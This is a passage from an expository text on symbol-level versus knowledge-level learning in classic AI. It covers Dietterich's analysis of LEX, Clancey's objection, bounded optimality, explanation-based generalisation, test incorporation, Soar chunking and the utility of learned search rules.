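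Almost anything learns at the knowledge level if the system boundary is drawn small enough. Even a simple memory unit does, because what it returns depends on what someone stored in it. Nothing learns if the boundary surrounds the entire universe, because no input can arrive from outside. In the database example, which falls between these extremes, the database gains knowledge when a user enters that Homer is a man. But the user already knew this, so a system that includes both the user and the database gains no knowledge.

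A gain in knowledge can remain visible when the system's boundary is widened. Suppose ID3 controls a machine that sorts objects into a bin for pretty things and a bin for ugly ones. After ID3 learns from the second example, the machine puts the large black circle in a different bin, so an observer of the whole machine can see that it has learned. LEX's heuristics, by contrast, don't change which integrals LEX could eventually solve.

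Dietterich notes that moving the boundary also changes the system's task. LEX has to solve integrals, while its store of heuristics has to evaluate possible steps. He objects that Simon's definition requires a task, but this objection also applies to some extent to his own approach, because an observer must choose a boundary and a goal before judging what a system has learned. The advantage of his approach is that it separates a gain in speed from a gain in knowledge once the observer has made these choices.

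### Clancey's objection

William Clancey, who worked on expert systems, argues in *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989) that knowledge is something observers attribute to an agent to explain recurring patterns in its interactions with its surroundings, not a substance stored inside it. He compares these patterns to tennis elbow, which nobody can explain by examining only the player or only the environment, because it results from a long history of interaction between them. For Clancey, looking for knowledge among an agent's internal mechanisms is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, like looking for a university among the members of its colleges.

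Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, gives the example of AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen. AARON drew people standing in gardens, and viewers saw depth in the pictures. The program followed simple two-dimensional rules, such as finding enough empty space for the next figure, and had no plan of the finished picture. A viewer who says AARON knows about depth is describing the drawings, and may not be describing anything in the program's memory.

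Clancey held that a knowledge-level description is always relative to an observer's point of view. He found support in Newell's remark that an observer and an agent can both function without any physical structure that is the knowledge. But Newell also thought that the knowledge level exists in nature, and a decade after his address he complained that nobody had taken this claim seriously.

Although Dietterich makes the boundary argument, he concedes in the rewritten chapter that knowledge is not a concrete substance and that an observer can't determine what a system knows simply by inspecting its internal structure. His analysis of LEX supports this. The store of heuristics gains knowledge, yet the problem solver loses none and LEX as a whole gains none. That would be impossible if knowledge were like water, which could enter the store only from the problem solver or from outside LEX.

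However, this does not show that knowledge can't be stored. A second copy of a book adds no information to a library, but both copies are on the shelves. Similarly, the heuristics could store, in a more convenient form, knowledge that the operators already imply. Dietterich's own 1986 description of LEX as re-representing its knowledge fits this view better than it fits Clancey's.

Clancey and Dietterich also differ about the environment. Dietterich attributes knowledge to a system whether or not that knowledge fits the world, so everything a system "knows" may be inaccurate. Clancey's descriptions apply to the agent and its environment together. Widening Dietterich's boundary to include everything that affects the agent would not reproduce Clancey's view, because no input could then arrive from outside and, by Dietterich's test, the combined system would never gain knowledge. A tennis player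 who learned to serve, for example, would not count as having learned.

Clancey makes a more radical claim about how minds work in *Situated Action* (1993), where he rejects the hypothesis that structures in the brain are similar in kind to the symbols that people write down. *Representations of Knowing* (Clancey, 1992), his reply to Sandberg and Wielinga, reports that they had seen "no strong reasons" to abandon the traditional approach. The boundary argument can't settle this dispute, because it leaves open what is inside the boundary. LEX's mechanism, by contrast, is known. Its heuristics are data structures that the problem solver reads, and deleting them would return LEX to the slow search it began with.

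## Prediction when computation is limited

A knowledge-level description of LEX predicts what the program would do with unlimited time and memory, but every actual run has limited amounts of both. Under such limits, the trained LEX can solve integrals that the untrained LEX can't, so an observer can tell the two apart without looking inside either. This is the main objection to calling symbol-level learning invisible.

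### The grandmaster and the novice

Dietterich himself raised a version of this objection in 1986, using chess as an example. An ordinary person who has just heard the rules plays badly, unlike his ideal player. He wrote that the knowledge-level prediction "fails totally" for real people and programs.

A knowledge-level description predicts actions that a real system has no time to work out, which is why Dietterich called the knowledge level a "radical approximation". Other levels of description don't fail in this way. For example, a logic designer's description of a circuit leaves out voltages, but its predictions about bits are normally correct.

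Dietterich's analysis of a grandmaster gives the same result as his analysis of LEX. The rules of the game already imply which positions win, so the grandmaster's years of study are symbol-level learning. By this analysis, the grandmaster knows no more about the game than a novice who has heard the rules. Dietterich found this "very unsatisfying", because grandmasters certainly seem to know more.

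He solved this by dividing the player into two systems. The first knows the rules and could in principle search every line of play to the end. The second is a large store of patterns, which psychologists call chunks, for recognising good and bad positions. Study leaves the first system unchanged but adds patterns to the second, so the second learns at the knowledge level.

The division shows where the learning happens, but it isn't enough to predict whether the grandmaster will beat the novice, which depends on the whole player. If the searcher could finish its search, it would find a perfect move by itself, and the patterns would never affect the game. They matter only because time runs out first, and how much they matter depends on how far the search has got by then. Dietterich's descriptions of the two parts don't include this information. Newell had accepted that an observer usually needs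 some symbol-level facts to predict behaviour, and the speed of the search is one of them.

Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird developed Soar, a general architecture for problem solving. Their paper *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (1989) defines a system as intelligent to the degree that it approximates a knowledge-level system. Perfect intelligence in this sense would require having no internal resource limits, so every real system falls short. The grandmaster comes closer than the novice, and so is the more intelligent chess player even though the two have the same knowledge of the game. On this definition, successful symbol-level learning makes a system more intelligent. But an observer can't predict from the definition alone which moves either player will find in two hours.

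### Logical omniscience

These failures come from assuming that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Logicians had been arguing about the same assumption since 1962, when the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published the possible-worlds account of knowledge. The account implies that an agent knows all these consequences and every tautology (a sentence, such as "it is raining or it is not raining", that is true in all possible worlds), which is called the problem of logical omniscience.

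*Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) collects some objections to logics that assume agents are deductively omniscient. A reviewer of Hintikka's book objected in 1964 that his versions of knowledge and belief were much too strong, and another philosopher wrote in 1972 that real people are "logically obtuse". Robert Stalnaker made a deeper objection in 1991. A deductively omniscient agent has no reason to compute anything, so a logic that assumes omniscience cannot explain why agents compute. The same objection applies to LEX, since an agent that already knew how to solve every integral would have no reason to practise.

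Klassen and colleagues also give the example of an instructor who truthfully tells a class that she expects an exam to be easy. This could help the students, perhaps because they would then know not to look for complicated answers. It would be meaningless to logically omniscient students, who would find every exam equally easy.

### Explicit and implicit belief

Hintikka had mentioned another reading of his theory, which he didn't favour, in which it describes what follows from an agent's knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) developed this idea into a logic with two kinds of belief. An agent's implicit beliefs include everything that follows from what it believes, while its explicit beliefs obey weaker rules.

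*Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, explains that a database could use this logic to answer questions. Ideally, the database would answer yes whenever the statement it is asked about follows from what users have entered. But every known method for deciding this can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the entries and the question. Levesque's logic allows a much faster test if the entries and the question are lists of clauses, where a clause is a statement of the form "A or B or C". In effect, the database answers yes if every clause in the question contains a clause that users have entered.

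Suppose a user enters "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is not a man, or Socrates is mortal". The database answers yes to "Is Socrates a man or a god?", because the clause "Socrates is a man or a god" contains the first entry. It can't confirm that Socrates is mortal, because "Socrates is mortal" contains neither entry. Every yes is correct, but this method misses conclusions that depend on combining two entries.

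Now suppose the database derives the sentence "Socrates is mortal" by some slower method and stores it. It has gained an explicit belief, but its implicit beliefs are unchanged. This is symbol-level learning. The grandmaster progressed in the same way, and has the same implicit beliefs as the novice but many more explicit ones.

Levesque's logic has a single cut-off between the two kinds of belief, so it treats an agent with an hour to think like an agent with a second. The later logic of Klassen and colleagues replaces the cut-off with numbered levels of effort. Level 0 contains what the agent can conclude without considering separate cases, which now includes the conclusion that Socrates is mortal. Level *k* also contains what it can conclude by considering cases nested up to *k* deep. For example, suppose an agent hears that Anna took the bus or the train, that she was late if she took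 the bus, and that she was late if she took the train. To conclude that Anna was late, the agent has to consider one case in which she took the bus and another in which she didn't, so the conclusion is in level 1.

Each level includes all the lower ones and contains only sentences that follow from the agent's information. If that information is finite, every consequence appears at some level. When an agent works out "Anna was late" and stores it, the sentence moves from level 1 to level 0, but the agent's implicit beliefs don't change. Klassen and colleagues don't model this kind of storage, but they mention a 1987 proposal by Rohit Parikh that allows it. Parikh's agent has a database and a procedure that works on a question up to a resource limit, then returns an answer or "I don't know". The procedure may also update the database as it works. The levels are only a rough measure of difficulty,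 since nobody had yet compared them with how hard people find the same inferences.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed another restriction in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Giordani's *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* reports that the standard approach now treats explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness, and proposes an alternative. Awareness in the ordinary sense doesn't explain the novice's weakness at chess, because a novice can be aware of the question "Is this position won?" and still be unable to answer it.

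### Algorithmic knowledge

Halpern and colleagues address that inability by including the agent's method of computation in the model. They divide an agent's internal state into an algorithm *A* and data *d*. The algorithm takes a sentence *s* and the data, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". They then define two kinds of knowledge:

- The agent implicitly knows *s* if *s* is true in every situation in which the agent would have the same internal state.
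- The agent algorithmically knows *s* if *A*(*s*, *d*) = "Yes".

The answer "No" means that the agent does not know *s*, which is different from knowing that *s* is false. "?" means that the agent couldn't compute whether it knows *s*. The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state because otherwise the definition would be too easy to satisfy. For any given sentence, either a program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" is right, but an agent that doesn't know which to run has learned nothing from them.

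An algorithm is sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct, and complete if it never returns "?". An algorithm that always returns "?" is trivially sound. Halpern and colleagues connect completeness with expertise, so an agent is more expert the less often its algorithm returns "?". By this measure the grandmaster is more expert than the novice, although both implicitly know the value of every position. The grandmaster's patterns are sometimes misleading, so the algorithm isn't perfectly sound, and its "Yes" answers are, strictly speaking, beliefs rather than knowledge.

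The odds in blackjack are against a naive player but favour a sufficiently skilled card counter. The card counter remembers cards from earlier rounds, which is extra data, and also has a better algorithm for deciding whether to draw. In chess, both players see the whole board, so the difference between a grandmaster and a novice lies mostly in the algorithm.

Cryptography makes the consequences of ignoring computation clearer. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published function, but decrypting it is easy only with a secret key, such as the factors of a particular large number. Someone who intercepts a message without the key has implicit knowledge of its content, because the encrypted text determines it, but can't use that knowledge without an enormous amount of computing. The large number is also published, and its factors follow from arithmetic, so by Dietterich's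 test a spy who already knows how to factor numbers learns nothing at the knowledge level by stealing the key, even though the spy can now read the messages.

Slow computation is only one reason why implicit knowledge gives wrong predictions. Suppose a programmer says that computer A stops sending a message once it knows that computer B has received it. A might get a message from a third computer that could have been sent only after B received A's. A then implicitly knows that B has received its message, and an observer relying on implicit knowledge would predict that A stops. But A usually continues until B's acknowledgement arrives, because its program checks only for that. Dietterich's later notion of computational closure handles this case correctly, since A would never make the inference however long it ran. The notion doesn't help with the spy or the novice, who would eventually get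 the answer.

Algorithmic knowledge doesn't specify how much time an agent has. Halpern and colleagues divide time into rounds and assume that the algorithm finishes within one round, but the modeler decides how much computation a round allows.

### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian ask which program an agent should run when thinking takes time. They call a system calculatively rational if it eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating. The untrained LEX comes close to this ideal. A chess program that always finds the right move also qualifies, even if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, so they consider the property of limited value.

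An agent function describes an agent's behaviour by giving its action at every moment, based on everything it has perceived so far. Doing nothing while still computing counts as an action, so two programs that print the same solution at different times have different agent functions. LEX's agent function therefore changes with training, even though its knowledge-level description doesn't.

An agent function is feasible on a machine if some program on that machine can produce every action at the right time. This is a much stricter condition than computability, which only requires a program that eventually produces each action. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on an ordinary personal computer could play chess optimally under tournament rules. A program that searched every line to the end would choose the best move for the position, but it would lose on time.

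They therefore look for the best program rather than the best actions. For a machine *M* and a set of environments *E*, a bounded-optimal program is

*l*ₒₚₜ = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that *M* can run,

where *V* is the average value of what happens when *M* runs *l* in those environments. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them must have the best average result in tournament chess, although nobody knows which. Unlike Dietterich's ideal chess player, this is a standard that some real program meets.

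The best program can change with the deadline. Russell and Subramanian give an example in which three procedures produce answers of quality 0.2 in two seconds, 0.5 in five seconds and 0.7 in seven seconds. An agent should run only the second procedure if it knows the deadline is six seconds, and only the third if it knows the deadline is eight seconds.

When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in order lets an agent use an earlier result if time runs out. In one simulation, a mail sorter had to read the zip code on each letter before the next one arrived. At about six letters per minute, the best sequence of neural networks, ordered from fast to accurate, performed about 7% better than the best single network. The improvement required no extra computing resources.

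The best program for a limited machine may not be a faster version of a correct one. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but have not proved, that calculatively rational programs may be poor starting points in the search for bounded-optimal ones. Suppose all of LEX's users give up after a minute. A bounded-optimal replacement could drop every method that takes longer, and so fail on some integrals that LEX would eventually have solved. Its users would be better off, but the change wouldn't be symbol-level learning, because it would alter the knowledge-level description.

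### A description for each budget

Adding a budget *t* for time, search steps or some other resource extends Dietterich's framework to limited computation. Dietterich did not propose this extension, and its closest precedent is the levels of effort in Klassen and colleagues' work. Let *S*(*t*) be the set of problems a system solves correctly within the budget, and *S*(∞) the set it would solve with no limit. If the system works the same way whatever its budget, and stops when it finds an answer, a larger budget never removes a problem from *S*(*t*).

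Symbol-level learning leaves *S*(∞) unchanged. In the ideal case, it enlarges *S*(*t*) for many finite budgets and never shrinks it. The earlier example illustrates this with two searches, one with five operators at every state and one with heuristics that leave two. The table shows the longest solution each search is guaranteed to find, assuming the heuristics always keep a shortest solution.

| Budget (states) | Five operators | Two operators |
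|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 steps | 4 steps |
| 200 | 3 steps | 6 steps |
| 20,000 | 6 steps | 13 steps |
| Unlimited | any length | any length |

With 200 states, the five-operator search can complete three layers, because 5 + 25 + 125 = 155. A fourth layer would bring the total to 780. The two-operator search can complete six layers with 126 states, and a seventh would bring its total to 254.

The five-operator search might still find a four-step solution by luck, whereas the two-operator search is certain to find it. After the earlier layers, the five-operator search can examine only 45 of the 625 states in the fourth layer. If there is only one such solution and it is equally likely to be anywhere in that layer, the chance of finding it is about 7%.

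The difference between the searches grows with the computation budget and disappears only when the budget is unlimited, which never happens in practice. An observer can therefore detect this learning by giving the system problems and a limited budget, without knowing anything about its data structures.

Real heuristics may not improve every *S*(*t*). Suppose a heuristic removes a two-step solution to some integral and leaves a six-step one. The untrained solver needs at most 30 states for that integral, and the trained solver needs at least 63. With a budget of 50 states, training makes LEX fail on a problem it used to solve, even though *S*(∞) is the same. The result also depends on which resource the observer counts, since a budget in states, for example, leaves out the time the solver spends checking its heuristics.

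### Which predictions each description supports

The description that assumes unlimited computation is enough to predict which answers are possible. If a problem is outside *S*(∞), the system won't solve it with any amount of computation. For example, LEX will never solve ∫ e^(−x²) dx, however much symbol-level learning it does.

To predict whether an answer will arrive by a deadline, the observer needs *S*(*t*) for that deadline. This description distinguishes the grandmaster from the novice, since both have to move before their time runs out. Predicting how much computation an answer will take requires *S*(*t*) for a range of budgets, because that amount is the smallest budget at which the problem enters the set. A single test at 200 states shows only whether the problem needs more than 200.

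Predicting a system's errors under time pressure requires more information than *S*(*t*), which doesn't specify what the system does when it fails. One program may print nothing, while another prints a guess. An algorithm that is sound in the sense of Halpern and colleagues returns "?", but a chess player has to move and may have to do so without checking the move properly. An observer therefore also has to record what the system would do at each moment if its time ran out then.

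Russell and Subramanian record the quality of these interrupted answers in a performance profile. If an agent runs their three procedures in order, it has no answer for the first two seconds, then one of quality 0.2 until the seventh second, 0.5 until the fourteenth, and 0.7 after that. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, the average quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. An observer who considered only what the agent could do with unlimited time would predict a quality of 0.7, which the agent never reaches before the deadline.

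## Turning proofs into faster rules

LEX generalised its heuristics from examples, so it could learn one that recommended a useless step or ruled out a necessary one. In the 1980s several research groups built programs that instead worked out why a single example succeeded and turned the explanation into a rule. This approach is called explanation-based learning. Ellman introduces it with the card game hearts, in which players try to avoid winning tricks that contain hearts.

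A student watches a teacher who has to follow the eight of hearts. The teacher holds the queen, seven, four and two of hearts, and plays the seven. The student explains the choice from the rules of the game. The winner of this trick will collect unwanted points, so the teacher should lose it. High cards may win later tricks, so the teacher should get rid of the highest card that is sure to lose now, which is the seven. This explanation doesn't depend on the scores, the number of tricks already played or the teacher's other suits. Leaving these out gives the student a general rule: when a trick contains hearts, play the highest legal card that is certain to lose it. The student could have reached the same rule by thinking about the game, without watching anyone.

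### Safe to stack

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, give a general method for doing this by computer. Their main example is a program that learns when it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with four things:

- **A goal concept.** It is safe to stack *x* on *y* if *y* is not fragile or if *x* is lighter than *y*.
- **A training example.** A red box with volume 1 and density 0.1 sits safely on a blue end table. The description also includes the owners of both objects.
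- **A domain theory.** This is a set of rules and facts about the subject. Weight is volume times density, one object is lighter than another if it weighs less, and an end table weighs 5 by default.
- **An operationality criterion.** The learned rule may use only properties that are easy to check, such as volume, density and whether one number is less than another.

Without the operationality criterion, the goal concept would itself be an acceptable answer, and the program would have nothing to learn.

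The program first proves that the example fits the goal concept:

1. The box has volume 1 and density 0.1, so it weighs 0.1.
2. The object underneath is an end table, so it weighs 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the end table.
4. It is therefore safe to stack the box on the end table.

The proof doesn't use colours or owners, so the program drops them. It must then determine how far to generalise the remaining facts. Replacing the two objects with *x* and *y* is not enough, because the rule would still require a volume of exactly 1 and a density of exactly 0.1. If the program also replaced those numbers with variables but changed nothing else, the rule would allow a box of any weight.

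The program avoids both errors through goal regression, which means working backward through the proof to find what each step requires. For *x* to be safe on *y* by this proof, *x* must be lighter than *y*. For that, the weight of *x* must be less than the weight of *y*. The weight of *x* is its volume times its density, and the weight of *y* is 5 if *y* is an end table. The program therefore stores this rule:

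If *y* is an end table and volume(*x*) × density(*x*) < 5, then *x* is safe to stack on *y*.

The 5 stays in the rule because it came from the domain theory, not from the box. Mitchell and colleagues point out that several earlier programs simply replaced constants with variables, which works for some proofs but not this one.

A different proof would lead to a different rule. Dietterich retells the example with an upper object of volume 3 and density 2 and a lower object of volume 5 and density 4. The proof calculates both weights, 6 and 20, and the rule becomes volume(*x*) × density(*x*) < volume(*y*) × density(*y*). This version works for any lower object, not just end tables, but the program needs the lower object's volume and density.

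A program that only looked for features shared by many examples would have trouble finding either rule. It would normally try simple conditions first, such as whether the owners are of different sexes, and there are a great many of these. A program that uses the proof can go straight to the product of volume and density.

Neither rule covers every safe pair. A heavy box is safe on a light table that isn't fragile, but the proof in the example didn't depend on fragility, so the rule doesn't include it. The program still needs its domain theory for such cases. Dietterich classifies the program as a symbol-level learner because it can judge any two objects before and after training. It can do so after training only if it keeps the theory alongside the new rule.

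On Dietterich's analysis, the program gains no knowledge from the training example, since it could already prove that the box was safe. Rosenbloom and Aasman discuss two papers from 1988 that went further and argued that such programs don't logically need examples. Partial evaluation, a technique that simplifies a program before it runs, could derive the same kind of rule from the domain theory alone. The example is still useful because a theory may imply a huge number of rules, and a case that has come up suggests which of them are worth storing.

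### Working backward from a solved integral

LEX2, the successor to LEX, applied this kind of reasoning to integration. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate it with ∫ 7x² dx. The solver moves the 7 outside the integral and then uses the power rule, which replaces ∫ xⁿ dx with xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), to get 7x³/3 + C. The program wants to know when it is useful to move a constant outside. It counts the step as useful if the integral is not yet solved and the step leads to one that the solver can solve. Its reasoning runs from the end of the solution to the beginning:

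1. The last expression is a solution because it has no integral sign.
2. The power rule produces such an expression from any function multiplied by ∫ xⁿ dx, as long as n is not −1.
3. Moving a constant outside produces an integral of that form if the original was ∫ kxⁿ dx, where k is a constant and n is not −1.

The program learns to move the constant outside the integral whenever the integrand is a constant times a power of x other than x⁻¹. LEX would have needed several labelled examples to learn a rule like this, including a negative one to discover the exception. LEX2 gets the exception from the power rule, which excludes x⁻¹ because it would otherwise divide by zero.

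A heuristic's condition has to be quick to check. The rule "use this operator when the result is solvable" is correct, but checking its condition would require the search that the heuristic was supposed to avoid.

The rule is also narrower than it could be. Moving the 7 outside helps with ∫ 7x⁻¹ dx too, because the solver can then replace ∫ x⁻¹ dx with ln |x|. LEX2's method would need another solved example to learn this. The proof shows only that the step works for certain integrals, so the solver must still be able to use the operator on others. Otherwise, it could miss the solution to ∫ 7x⁻¹ dx.

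What the program proves also depends on how its designers define "useful". Mitchell and colleagues suggest that changing the goal concept could make the program learn only steps on the most efficient path to a solution. This proof would be harder, because one solved integral is enough to show that a path reaches a solution, but showing that the path is the most efficient also requires information about the alternatives.

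### Moving the test into the generator

In 1986 Dietterich sketched a general theory of symbol-level learning. He imagined starting with the simplest possible problem solver, in which a generator produces candidate answers and a test accepts or rejects each one. The solver becomes faster when a programmer, or a learning program, moves part of the test into the generator, so that every candidate passes that part automatically. Dietterich called this test incorporation.

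The earlier sorting example, in which a naive program becomes selection sort, is a case of test incorporation. The table shows the change for ten different numbers, as the generator repeatedly finds the smallest number left and places it next.

| Numbers the generator has placed | Comparisons used to place them | Orderings left to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,628,800 |
| 1 | 9 | 362,880 |
| 2 | 17 | 40,320 |
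| 5 | 35 | 120 |
| 9 | 45 | 1 |

In the last row, the generator contains the whole test. The figures 3,628,800 and 45 are not directly comparable, because the first counts orderings and the second counts comparisons, and testing an ordering also takes comparisons. Suppose the naive test compares neighbouring numbers from left to right and stops at the first pair in the wrong order. If the sorted list comes last, the naive program makes 6,235,300 comparisons, against 45 for selection sort.

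LEX2 fits the same pattern. Its generator produces sequences of integration operators, and its test checks whether the final expression still has an integral sign. Reasoning backward from this test gives a condition on the initial expression, which the solver can check before applying any operators.

The idea also describes Dendral, a program that scientists used to work out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrum is a measurement of the fragments that a molecule breaks into. Dietterich and Bennett explain in *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving* that Dendral's generator typically produced millions of structures if it had only the chemical formula. Dendral therefore analysed the spectrum first. If the spectrum ruled out a group of atoms, the generator never built a structure containing that group.

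Dietterich claimed that every improvement to a generate-and-test program takes this form. He also thought a small set of techniques would be enough, though he admitted nobody had shown this. In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Bennett and Dietterich investigate whether test incorporation alone could provide a general theory of AI methods. But Dietterich and Bennett give an example that test incorporation can't handle by itself.

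In this example, a program searches a family database for pairs of full brothers. The test requires two different males who have the same two parents. With 100 people in the database, the naive generator produces all 100 million combinations of two possible brothers and two possible parents. The generator can instead take the first brother only from the males and both parents only from his recorded parents. If 50 of the people are male and nobody has more than two recorded parents, this leaves at most 50 × 2 × 2 × 100 = 20,000 combinations.

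A better program would stop looking for a person's parents after finding two. Test incorporation can't produce that program, because the test doesn't include the fact that people have exactly two parents. Somebody has to supply that fact, and the shortcut is only as reliable as the fact itself. If a clerk has entered a stepfather as a third parent, the original program will check all three, but the faster one may stop after two and miss a pair of brothers.

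Test incorporation also makes a program harder to adapt to a new problem. Dietterich and Bennett note that when the test is separate, a programmer can replace it and leave the generator alone. For example, to make the naive sorting program sort in descending order, the programmer changes only the test. Selection sort has no separate test, so the programmer has to find and change the comparison inside the generator.

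Sometimes a program receives part of its test while it is running. Suppose a program has to guess a number from 1 to 100, and a referee tells it whether each guess is too high or too low. If it guesses 50 and the referee answers "too low", the program can restrict its generator to 51 through 100. By always guessing the middle of the remaining range, it needs at most seven guesses, while a program that ignored the answers might need 100. The program couldn't have deduced the referee's answers from what it already knew, so it gains knowledge as well as speed. Dietterich regarded deductive knowledge-level learning as this combination of a symbol-level learner and outside input.

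### Chunking in Soar

Soar, a problem-solving architecture, turns its own reasoning into rules as it works. Rosenbloom and colleagues explain that it stores all its long-term knowledge as rules that pair conditions with actions. It solves a problem by choosing one operator after another, based on preferences its rules supply. When the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it, for instance by trying out the competing operators and comparing the results.

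Once the subgoal produces a result, Soar adds a new rule to its memory through a process called chunking. The result becomes the action of the new rule. To find the conditions, Soar traces the result back through the rules and facts that produced it until it reaches facts it had before the subgoal began.

Suppose Soar controls a robot that has to push a red box out of a room, and it can't decide between the left door and the right door. In the subgoal it tries the left door, finds that the box is wider than the doorway, and rejects that door. The trace leads back to the two widths but not to the box's colour, because no rule used the colour. The new rule therefore rejects pushing any box through a doorway narrower than the box. The next time Soar considers a doorway that is too narrow for a box, it rejects that door immediately.

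Chunking leaves a rule out of the trace if it only makes one option more desirable than another, as with a rule that made Soar try the left door first. The rule's conditions therefore do not become conditions of the chunk. Rosenbloom and colleagues explain that these preferences affect how efficiently Soar reaches a goal but not whether the result is correct. The learning mechanism thus incorporates Dietterich's distinction between implementation and specification.

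Many programs save time by caching, which means storing an answer so they don't have to calculate it again. An ordinary cache would store only the result for this particular box and door. Dietterich calls chunking "generalized caching" because the stored rule also applies to other boxes and doors for which the same reasoning would hold.

*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general learning mechanism. Dietterich agreed that it was general in the sense that it could be part of many different problem solvers. But he argued that chunking by itself could provide only symbol-level learning, because it speeds up calculations that Soar would have done anyway.

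### Storing what the system did not know

Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell, who developed Soar, showed in *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar* (1987) that chunking could also help the system acquire knowledge. They used it to memorise information from outside, in tasks such as recalling strings of letters. They had to solve two problems, which Rosenbloom and Aasman describe in their later paper.

Suppose a user wants Soar to remember that the word "lamp" goes with the word "river". If Soar reads "lamp" from its input and passes it on as a result, the trace will lead back to the input. The new rule will then recall "lamp" only when "lamp" is already in the input, which is useless. Soar therefore makes its own copy of the word from letters already in memory, using the input only to guide its search for the right letters. Chunking leaves this guidance out of the trace, so the new rule doesn't require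 "lamp" to be in the input.

But a rule with no conditions would recall "lamp" all the time, along with everything else Soar had memorised. Soar avoids this by making the copy depend on a cue. In the example, the finished rule recalls "lamp" when Soar encounters the cue "river".

Before the user's input, Soar could have put together the letters of "lamp" or any other word, but it had no reason to connect any of those words with "river". The input determined which of the possible rules it stored. This is why Rosenbloom and Aasman reject the argument that examples are logically unnecessary, which assumes that the system believes its whole domain theory from the start. When a theory contains elements that the system can generate but does not yet believe, as in their example of the dolphin that might be a mammal, the system needs examples to decide what to believe.

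Their 1990 system went further and learned a general concept, which objects counted as "good", from several examples. The first good object was a large square on wheels. Soar used a built-in hierarchy of categories to list what the definition might require. Mobility could be "wheeled", "mobile" or anything; shape could be "square", "regular", "polygon" or anything; and size could be "large" or anything. This makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible definitions.

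The second good object was a large ellipse on tracks, which ruled out "wheeled", "square", "regular" and "polygon" and left four definitions. The third object, a large rectangle that couldn't move, was not good. Mobility was the only feature in the remaining definitions that it lacked, so Soar concluded that a good object had to be mobile. That left two definitions, one for large mobile objects and one for mobile objects of any size.

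Rosenbloom and Aasman call this nondeductive learning. However, the system can express only a finite number of definitions, so Grosof's exception applies, and an observer could describe its reasoning as deduction from the belief that one of those definitions is correct. Rosenbloom and Aasman acknowledge that chunking stored the results of the induction but did not make them more general. Under either description, the generalisation came from the hierarchy of categories and the rules for eliminating definitions, both of which the researchers had put into the domain theory.

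### What a proof can justify

Mitchell and colleagues presented their method as an answer to a weakness of inductive programs such as ID3, which cannot justify their generalisations. Ellman calls a generalisation justified if it follows logically from the system's background knowledge and training examples. The stacking rule meets this definition, while ID3's conclusion that all red objects are pretty does not.

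Dietterich considered the comparison "misguided". The stacking program can justify its rule because it could already give the right answer for every pair of objects that the rule covers. A program that learns something from outside does not yet have the right answer, so it cannot prove its rule. The two kinds of program do different tasks, so the success of one does not show a fault in the other.

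Without a domain theory, the program in the stacking example sees only a red box sitting safely on a blue end table. It could infer that red objects are safe on blue ones, that boxes are safe on end tables, or that anything is safe on anything. More examples would eliminate some of these rules, but several would still fit, and they would disagree about objects the program had not seen. To choose among them, the program needs a bias, such as ID3's preference for small decision trees.

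Mitchell and colleagues listed the domain theory among the method's inputs and argued that an intelligent agent would have the necessary knowledge for many of the problems it faced. Where that knowledge is available, using it is better than guessing. Ellman adds that people can inspect a domain theory and correct it before giving the program any examples. A preference for small trees is harder to check in this way because it isn't a statement about the world.

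But a valid proof doesn't make a rule true. The stacking program assumes that end tables weigh 5. If a particular end table is fragile and weighs only 3, the learned rule will approve stacking a box that weighs 4 on it, although the box is heavier than the table. The program would have made the same mistake before training, when it worked from the domain theory, but more slowly.

An explanation may also fall short of a proof. Patrick Winston's program ANALOGY, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss, learned to recognise cups. It explained why a cup was stable by comparing it with a brick, whose stored description recorded that its flat bottom made it stable. The program then generalised as if a flat bottom made any object stable. Its memory contained no such rule, and a tall vase with a flat bottom may still fall over.

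Dietterich's own example of a program that mixed proof with induction is LEAP, which learned to design computer chips. LEAP used its domain theory to prove that each design step in its training examples was legal, and generalised the proof into a rule. Up to this point, the learning was symbol-level. But LEAP then chose these steps over other legal steps that it had not seen, on the assumption that the examples showed good designs as well as legal ones. The proofs did not support this assumption, because they established only that the steps were legal. After training, LEAP produced a different range of designs.

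A proof also does not show that a rule will save work. Dietterich cites Richard Keller, one of the researchers behind explanation-based generalisation, who observed that LEX2's rule for moving constants outside an integral applies even to ∫ 0x² dx, where the solver must then integrate x² before multiplying the result by zero.

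## When learned rules cost time or change answers

A program that learns search rules can fall short of symbol-level learning in two ways. It may still find every answer but take longer, or it may get faster but lose answers it could find before.

In Keller's example, ∫ 0x² dx, LEX2 wastes a little time but still reaches the correct answer. According to Dietterich, Keller's general point was that a rule can fail to improve performance even if it uses only properties that are easy to check.

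### What a rule is worth

A rule also takes up time when the program tests it and finds that it doesn't apply. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) therefore argued in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that a rule is effective only if using it saves more time in total than testing it takes. They were working on PRODIGY, a planning program at Carnegie Mellon University that learned search rules from explanations of its successes and failures. Minton (1988) wrote in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning* that most earlier programs of this kind had not made this comparison.

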